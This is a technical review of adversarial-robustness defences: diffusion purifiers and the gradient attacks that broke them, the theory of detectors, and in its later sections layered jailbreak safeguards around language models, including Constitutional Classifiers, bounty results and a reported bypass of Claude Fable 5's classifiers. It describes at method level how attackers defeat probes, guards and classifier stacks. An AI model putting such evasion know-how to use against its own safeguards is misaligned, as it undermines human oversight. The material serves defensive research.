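SAFER's filters remove fine detail from an image whether or not an attacker put it there. In purification, a generative model trained on ordinary images rebuilds the whole input, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt version. A detector leaves the image unchanged but rejects it if it looks suspicious. Developers can add a purifier or a detector to a finished classifier without retraining it. The best-known purifier has lost a large part of its claimed robustness under stronger attacks, though not all of it, and a theorem gives good reason to doubt most of the high figures claimed for detectors.

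### How DiffPure works

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It treats an image x in three steps:

1. Shrink the image's values slightly and add Gaussian noise.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

Step 1 produces

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

where η is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the usual scale for diffusion models. After the shrinking, an attacker's change of 8/255 amounts to 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. The noise might therefore drown the attacker's change, and the diffusion model would then fill in detail typical of real photographs. Adding more and more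 noise doesn't work, because heavy noise also hides the object, and the model may turn a cat into a convincing dog.

Comparing single values makes the defence look stronger than it is, though. An attacker changes all 3,072 values in one coordinated pattern, whereas independent noise mostly cancels out. Measured along the attacker's pattern, the change has a size of 3.3 and the noise only 0.32. Much of the change therefore survives step 1, and the defence depends on how the diffusion model, which is also a neural network, responds to it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that a gradient attack on the complete system works largely by steering the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

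Purification also does not restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers mostly smooth an attacker's changes into a consistent response and rarely reverse them.

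### Why the first figure was too high

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%, almost the same as Wang and colleagues reached with adversarial training a year later. The defence was difficult to test because an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and backpropagation normally keeps the internal results of all the steps in memory at once. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) could not fit more than 150 steps of another multi-step purifier into a graphics card's memory, even for a single CIFAR-10 image.

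Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient without storing the steps. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work showed that adaptive attacks using this method are flawed. BPDA needs even less memory because it leaves the purifier out of the backward pass, but it performs even worse as an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities* suggests that this is because a diffusion model alters even a clean image considerably. JPEG compression and simple filters leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker loses little by ignoring them when computing the gradient.

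Two 2023 papers approximated the gradient better. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* took the gradient through a denoising process with fewer, longer steps. *DiffAttack* added a surrogate loss that rewards disrupting the intermediate images, because the gradient of the ordinary classification loss tends to vanish or explode during backpropagation through the steps. Du and colleagues then calculated the gradient exactly.

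| Test of DiffPure | How the attack got its gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, BPDA | left out the purifier | 81.45% |
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint approximation | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | approximation with a surrogate loss | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EoT | shorter denoising process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | exact, scored over 50 purifications | 42.75% |

The DiffPure result is rated "lowered" because its accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 42.75%. Du and colleagues used 510 test images, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so the last three attacks in the table are too close to tell which is strongest. But several groups working separately have now measured DiffPure's accuracy in the low or middle forties. *ADBM* reports 45.83%, according to Liu and Wei.

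AutoAttack is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim found it weaker against them than PGD with EoT, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) switched from AutoAttack to PGD for similar reasons.

### Recomputing the steps instead of storing them

MEFA obtains the exact gradient through gradient checkpointing, which works like this:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the image and the noise at each step.
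2. Go back to the last step, load its saved image and noise, and recompute that one step.
3. Calculate how the step's output depends on its input, and multiply the gradient so far by the result.
4. Discard the step's internal results and do the same for the step before it.

If D is one denoising step, which turns the image x with index t into the one with index t − 1 using the noise z, then item 3 is the chain rule:

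$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The graphics card holds the intermediate values for only one step at a time, however many steps there are, and the saved images go to the computer's ordinary memory, but the attack takes about twice as long. When the attack recomputes a step, it has to reuse the saved noise, because new noise would change the step.

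Du and colleagues ran 100 attack steps, averaged each gradient over 20 purifications, and applied the same attack to two other purifiers. All the figures are for the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy, 50 purifications | Robust accuracy, one purification | Robust accuracy, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
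| Discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

The discrete model uses a fixed list of noise levels, whereas DiffPure treats noise as changing continuously. *DiffAttack* had left the discrete model with 54.69% robust accuracy. The purifier's training images also matter. A discrete purifier trained on photographs of food had 82.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 7.65% robust accuracy.

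An energy-based purifier uses a network U that gives ordinary-looking images a low energy. It moves the input downhill in small steps and adds noise z each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big) + \eta\, z^{(k)}$$

Here η is a step size. The original defence took 1,500 such steps and claimed 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA.

Du and colleagues got the 6.08% after retraining the original network with a smooth activation function. The formula suggests why they needed to. Each purification step already contains the slope of U, so the attacker's gradient depends on how that slope changes. In a network built from straight-line pieces, the slope is constant almost everywhere, so the exact gradient through the purifier is the same as if the purifier did nothing, which is what BPDA assumes. For the original, non-smooth network, Du and colleagues report 53.5%, and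 they leave better attacks on such networks to future work. The original claim has therefore not been refuted, but a close copy of the defence lost nearly all its accuracy under attack, so the 54.90% is not solid evidence of robustness.

### One purification or many

DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same altered image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Taking a majority vote over many runs makes the result for each image more consistent, whether right or wrong. If the classifier is right on 70% of an image's purified versions, a majority vote over 50 versions is right more than 99% of the time, but if it is right on only 30%, the vote is almost never right.

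Voting over repeated purifications raises accuracy on unaltered images, because most of them are classified correctly on most runs. DiffPure's rose from 89.00% with one purification to 93.33% with 50. Under attack, voting can raise or lower accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from 45.69% to 42.75% in the main test but rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs instead of counting votes, which has much the same effect.

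The rule for stopping an attack also affects the measured accuracy. If a tester checks one purification after every attack step and stops at the first error, some of the recorded successes are due only to an unlucky random purification. When Du and colleagues saved *DiffAttack*'s images and retested each one with 50 purifications, DiffPure classified 61.57% correctly, compared with the 46.88% originally reported.

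Kassis and colleagues also report a worst-case score, in which an image counts as robust only if all ten of its purifications lead to the right label, because a spammer can submit the same image repeatedly until one purification fails. An image that passes each trial 90% of the time passes ten in a row only 35% of the time. The worst-case score suits a service that allows repeated attempts. If a service can run ten purifications on every image, the vote is suitable.

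### DiffBreak's corrections

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the recomputed steps match the original ones, and Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. Their toolkit, DiffBreak, makes five corrections:

- It runs many purifications in parallel, up to 128 on CIFAR-10, because averages over a few gave erratic gradients.
- It fixes a rounding error through which the recomputed steps could use slightly different noise levels from the originals.
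- It records all the random noise and reuses it in the backward pass.
- It follows the gradient through "guidance". Some purifiers consult the original input at every step, and ordinary checkpointing ignores the influence that the attacker has along this path.
- It repairs a faulty version of Lee and Kim's approximation in the code of an earlier attack, DiffHammer.

With a single purification and only ten attack steps, the corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test. The table shows longer runs of AutoAttack against a larger classifier, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with ten purifications each. GDMP is a guided purifier.

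| Purifier | Gradient | All ten must be right | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

DiffPure's 39.45% under a majority vote is close to Du and colleagues' 42.75%, although the two teams wrote their own code and used different classifiers. This agreement is the best evidence that the true figure for this kind of attack is near 40%.

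Including guidance in the attack's gradient lowered measured accuracy most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its paper claimed 92.67% accuracy under attack, but that attack had no meaningful gradient to follow because standard software doesn't compute the second derivatives that guidance requires by default. When the attack included them, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% in the worst case.

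Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise hides less well. It cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13%, even when the classifier's answer was decided by a vote over 128 purified copies. The attack is limited by perceived difference instead of ε = 8/255, so this result doesn't lower the figures above. It does show that DiffPure gives little protection against another kind of change that people would barely notice.

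### When the attacker knows the random draws

A different test gave a much lower figure for diffusion purification, 16.8%. Liu and Wei report this figure from another team's work, and ran the same kind of test themselves. The tester fixes the purifier's random numbers, attacks the resulting deterministic system, and scores it with the same random numbers. In Liu and Wei's version, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% when the random numbers were not fixed to 23.7% when they were fixed and known to the attacker.

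A white-box attacker normally doesn't know these random numbers, because a deployed purifier draws them after the attacker has submitted the image. The 16.8% figure therefore measures how much protection would remain without the randomness. It would apply directly only to a system that reused its random numbers or let an attacker predict them.

The remaining robustness seems to come from compression. With the random draws fixed, Liu and Wei found that purification shrank a small region around an image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so the classifier receives a reduced version of the attacker's change. More noise steps increased both the shrinking and the robustness. After 10 steps, small random changes kept 55% of their size and robust accuracy was 0.1%; after 50 steps, the figures were 30% and 8.6%.

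Liu and Wei regard everything beyond this as gradient masking. A change made for one set of random draws points in almost the wrong direction for another, and even averaging over many draws gives only a weak match. They are right that such averaging leaves room for stronger attacks. But an attacker who can't know the draws needs one change that works for most of them. For some images, there may be no such change within the limit, in which case the randomness protects the image rather than just hiding a weakness.

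The same doubt applies to defences that add randomness on purpose. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) increased the share of noise that was freshly drawn at each denoising step, and the robust accuracy they measured rose almost in proportion. Either explanation would produce that result, and only the team's own tests support the result itself.

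### NADD and realistic compression

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognisable, each denoising step combines the diffusion model's output with a pull towards a target near the input. The target lies at a random distance between two limits, close enough to preserve the object but not so close that the purifier copies the attacker's change. The pull weakens over time and stops before denoising ends. Without the early stop, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack along with the image.

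NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, so an attacker can compute full gradients through it. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy was 59.52% under PGD with EoT and 71.09% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that 71.09% is higher than the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in their comparison. But PGD with EoT was the stronger attack on NADD, and 59.52% is below the 63.38% of the best adversarially trained network of the same size.

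They also claim that NADD set a record on ImageNet, with 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The adversarially trained networks they compare it with reach at most 39.11%, but the network to which Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse had already scored 59.56% in 2024. NADD has a clearer advantage in speed. It purifies an ImageNet picture in about one second, while an earlier method with eight rounds of diffusion took 47 seconds.

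NADD is rated "untested". An outside attack should follow the gradient through both the denoising and the pull towards the input, because omitting a similar path made MimicDiffusion look robust.

Compression cleans an image with less computation. JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice, which may also remove an attacker's change, but earlier researchers bypassed this defence by building a JPEG step with usable gradients. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested newer compressors based on neural networks. Some are designed only to stay close to the original, while others generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result look real. The figures are for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, under the most effective of several adaptive attacks (for MRIC, they used only PGD).

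| Compressor | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | – | 0.24% | – |
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |

The attacks included BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor, and an attack that tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible. The realistic version did better in every pair. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism offers inherent robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the gain. That conclusion needs stronger support, because their attacks normally ran for only ten steps, and defences in earlier sections lost many more points when attackers used hundreds. Independent researchers have not tested the realistic versions. Even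 if the figures hold, they are well below those of adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

### Purifiers with robust classifiers and certificates

An adversarially trained classifier can be placed behind a purifier to resist whatever part of the attack survives the cleaning, but the two may not work well together. The training covers changes of up to 8/255 (8 brightness levels) around an ordinary image, while Liu and Wei found that purification moved the most affected value by about 80 levels. On the other hand, a purifier that shrinks the attacker's change leaves the classifier with less to resist.

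Kassis and colleagues tested the combination against their attack, which uses smooth changes. DiffPure kept 0.78% accuracy with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 and 2.73% with an ordinarily trained one, so adversarial training didn't help against a kind of change it hadn't covered. We can't infer from this how the combination would do at ε = 8/255, where the adversarially trained classifier has robustness of its own.

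Denoising is more reliable as part of randomised smoothing. Denoised smoothing, from 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier needs no special training on noisy images. The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together, as it would any other classifier. Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model as the denoiser.

DiffPure's first step already supplies the right kind of noise. Dividing the noisy image by √α gives the original plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

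$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

so a developer can choose α to match the noise level that the certificate requires. A single run of DiffPure, without the vote over many noisy copies, has no certificate.

### What a detector's claim implies

Some defences reject suspicious images because this seems easier than finding their true labels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and bypassed them all. Many of the methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

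Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why high claims for detectors deserve suspicion. Call a detector robust on an image, up to a limit ε, if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same image up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

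1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2, and the detector rejects the result. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because it accepts x, which is within ε/2 of the attacked input. Whichever image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked input, and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The same logic explains why an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

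The search in item 2 is generally intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a classifier that anyone could use. It also leaves open the possibility that unlimited computation during classification makes robustness easier to achieve. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because the construction needs no additional training data and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation. A claim that a detector is robust thus implies an equally strong claim about a slow classifier, which readers can compare with what real classifiers achieve.

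Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted them from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had 5% ordinary errors, missed 19% of attacks and rejected 20% of clean images, which leaves a claim of at least 56%. These are four of the CIFAR-10 results, with the best classifiers he had available in 2021:

| Year of detector | Its limit ε | Accuracy it claims | Best classifier at ε/2 |
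|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| 2021 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Unless these detectors were an unrecognised breakthrough, the attacks used to test them were too weak, and stronger attacks had already broken many of them. Passing the comparison, as the detector in the last row does, shows only that the claim is plausible.

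Certified results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The theorem requires a true measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, which are usually limited by the size of the patch.

The same comparison applies to ensembles that can refuse an input, such as Mahmood and colleagues' mixture. The fair comparison for its 88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a single network attacked at half the limit. Such a network would score considerably higher than the 70% that the best single member reached at the full limit.

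## Stacks of safeguards around language models

Developers also put detectors around language models, usually several at once, to stop jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer, such as help with making a weapon, from a model trained to refuse. The argument for stacking safeguards is similar to the one for ensembles, since a jailbreak that gets past one may fail against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this idea on two small open models and found that most of the safeguards did almost nothing against an attacker who knew about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published much better figures for its own stack, but they come mainly from tests that it organised and scored itself.

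### Testing without an ε

Text has no agreed ε, and an attacker can write a prompt of any length that doesn't have to look harmless to a person. There is also no correct label to compare the output with, so a grader, usually another language model, judges whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. This leaves no real equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255 for images. The result depends on the number of attempts allowed, the attacker's skill, and the grader's threshold for harm.

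Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model list the technical details that a full answer to each harmful question would contain. A grader then counted how many of those details each answer included. In Anthropic's later tests, an answer counts as harmful if it includes at least half as many details as the answer from a model without safeguards. For example, if the unguarded model covers 10 of 12 details, an answer that covers five counts as harmful.

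Jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, which limits attackers a little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

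Graders also make mistakes. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same grader the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. It refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successful attacks. One of the two researchers labelled a sample by hand, and these labels matched the grader's on 63 of the 80 answers it had judged consistently. A difference of a few points between two safeguards therefore means little, but errors of this size can't explain a fall of 70 points.

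### The usual layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack has seven safeguards of five kinds:

- **Input filters** look for unusual text. One measures how likely the protected model finds each stretch of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The other uses a simple statistic and no model.
- **A guard classifier** is a separate language model, here with 8 billion parameters, trained to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy.
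- **Probes** read the protected model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed put one probe on an early layer and one on a middle layer.
- **A protective system prompt** is an instruction, added before the user's text, that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests.
- **A vote over altered copies** changes 10% of the characters in each of four copies of the prompt and collects the model's response to each. If most of the responses are refusals, it returns a refusal, and otherwise it returns one of the answers.

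A probe is usually just a weighted sum. With h for the activations, w for the learned weights and b for a constant, it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The protected model has to compute h anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run.

In the complete stack, any layer can block a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

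### What each safeguard stopped

The main tests used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated every attack three times. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and looked for prompts that would get past it. One attack was an automated search that tried about 720 prompts per request. The other used a language model as the attacker and tried about 24 prompts per request.

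The table shows each attack's success rate in per cent. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Automated search | Attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Simple text filter | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early-layer probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
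| Middle-layer probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Protective system prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Vote over altered copies | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard classifier | 3 | 19 | 26 |

The guard classifier lowered the success rate of the automated search from 74% to 3%, a far larger drop than any other safeguard achieved. But 19% of the attacker model's attempts got past the guard, even though that attacker tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard held against the other 81%, although 78% of the attacker model's attempts failed even with no safeguard.

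Unlike the guard, the protective system prompt didn't help against the automated search but cut the attacker model's success from 22% to 7%, the lowest figure in that column. Combining the two might therefore protect against both attacks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report no such test. The system prompt also made the model refuse 39% of the harmless requests.

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording and none of the prompts the search produced. The early-layer probe mostly detected topics. It distinguished two collections of harmless text from each other better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

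### Whether the same requests get past each layer

The joint-failure formula for ensembles includes the correlation between two defences' failures on the same input. Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't measure this correlation, because each attack produces its own prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ask three questions: whether the same harmful requests get past each layer, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds. The answers can differ completely, because an attacker might get every request past a filter with one set of prompts and past a guard with another, without any single prompt getting past both.

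To test whether the same requests succeed against different safeguards, the researchers recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard and correlated the lists. Some requests are easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguard, and this alone makes the lists similar. A high correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two safeguards share a weakness.

As a control, they attacked the unprotected model several times and found that two runs correlated at 0.620 on average. If two runs each succeed on 74 of 100 requests, that correlation means both succeed on about 67 of the same requests, compared with about 55 if the runs were unrelated. The correlation between two safeguards would have to be clearly above 0.620 to be evidence that they share a weakness.

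None of the 21 pairs did. The highest correlation was 0.646, between the two probes, while the control varied from 0.564 to 0.658 depending on the runs compared. The six pairs that include the guard had correlations of 0.110 or less, far below the control, because the guard blocks nearly everything and leaves few successes to correlate. For the other 15 pairs, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request.

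The safeguards' failures were still far from independent, but it is unclear from the experiment whether any of the overlap comes from the safeguards rather than from the requests and the model. This matters when choosing complementary layers by correlating their test results, because two safeguards that do nothing could have a correlation of 0.6.

### Whether layers fail on the same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed also collected 800 finished attack prompts and ran every safeguard on all of them. The guard blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, and the simple text filter 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so they failed on exactly the same prompts, a correlation of 1.000.

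Running the unprotected model on the same prompts shows why the results for the filter and the early probe are correlated. Without that run, a tester could wrongly conclude that the two detect the same thing, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including it in every such comparison. These figures come from a part of their study that they did only once.

### What gets past the assembled stack

The attacker's success rate against all seven layers together was 2%, about the same as against the guard alone. So few successes reveal little about the other six layers, so Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked those six together without the guard. When the six were tested separately, 47% of requests had got past every one of them, which would predict a 47% success rate against the combination. The measured rate was 57%. This was lower than the 65% for the best of the six on its own, but the improvement was less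 than half of what was predicted.

They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. In each case, more attacks got through than expected from testing each safeguard separately.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers, but chance probably explains much of them. The search sometimes fails on a request it could have solved, and each such failure lowers the predicted success rate as if a safeguard had blocked the attack. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but only about 67% of requests succeed in both, so the same calculation would show a seven-point drop from two safeguards that don't exist. The two input filters, which blocked almost nothing, also had a seven-point gap, with 65% predicted and 72% measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed's practical advice holds either way, because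 separate tests make a stack look safer than it is and only an attack on the whole stack can measure its protection. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) have also defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

### False refusals

A stack that blocks every request flagged by any layer also blocks the harmless requests that each layer flags by mistake. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

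Nobody was attacking, so chance in an attacker's search can't explain this gap. The layers interact here because the system prompt changes the model's input and the vote changes it again, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

The stack refused 83% of the benchmark's harmless requests, but these were written to resemble harmful ones, so most users would see a lower refusal rate. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in another set, chosen to test for excessive refusals. Setting thresholds on ordinary text gave little indication of either result. The middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

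### How far these results reach

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model, which refuses much more readily. The search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, which was too few for a stable control, and the three comparisons between runs gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The six layers without the guard gave a similar result to before, with 1.3% predicted and 6.3% measured. Llama-2 refused half of the benchmark's harmless requests even without safeguards, and all of them with the full stack.

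The study, a preprint, tested only two small, old models and one stack of safeguards, using single questions rather than conversations. It doesn't establish how larger models or commercial safeguards would behave. The method also works worst for safeguards that almost never fail, where it would be most useful, because there are too few failures to correlate.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

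Commercial developers can train larger classifiers on far more data. Anthropic's first published system puts one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. Both learn from harmful and harmless examples that a language model writes using a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is allowed and what is not. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

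Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Participants tried to make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

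The prototype refused far too many ordinary requests to be usable, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, it lowered the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

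The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak didn't hold for this design. People in a later bug bounty found one, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues then ran a new round of attacks on a system of this design and recorded 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts. Four of the bypasses produced answers to every target question at half detail or better, and these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

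### The cascade that replaced them

Each of the older classifiers judged only one side of a conversation, which attackers had exploited. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that judges the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more compute, so they put a lighter first stage in front of it. They note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast topic filter as the first stage.

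In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the activations of all the model's layers. Training it was awkward because each example has only one label for the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly. They averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time and gave position t in the text the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

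where z̄ is the averaged score and τ a constant, set to 1. If a text had just two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, their weights would be 0.1% and 99.9%. The probe can thus call a harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides by a weighted average of the two raw scores:

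$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, this kind of combination of a probe and a classifier let fewer attacks through than either part alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that they pick up different signals. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and the team chose the weights for this comparison on the same data it used for the test. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker got around a probe completely, though that probe was simpler and the attacker could check every prompt against it.

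The table compares the four systems. A serious bypass is an attack that gets more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
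| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to measure, and Anthropic puts the final system's extra computation at about 1%. The final system's advantage in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious bypasses, and if the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target questions, rewards and protected models also changed between rounds.

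The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, comparing 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. In the newer comparison, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. None of these rates can be compared with Alotaibi and Ahmed's 83%, because very little real traffic resembles a request for a weapon.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Those later jailbreaks are a good reason to treat the final system's result as provisional.

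### Wider margins on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers activated in under 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

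Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that a small bypass lets through only those requests.

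Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine programming. That figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will block new ones. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

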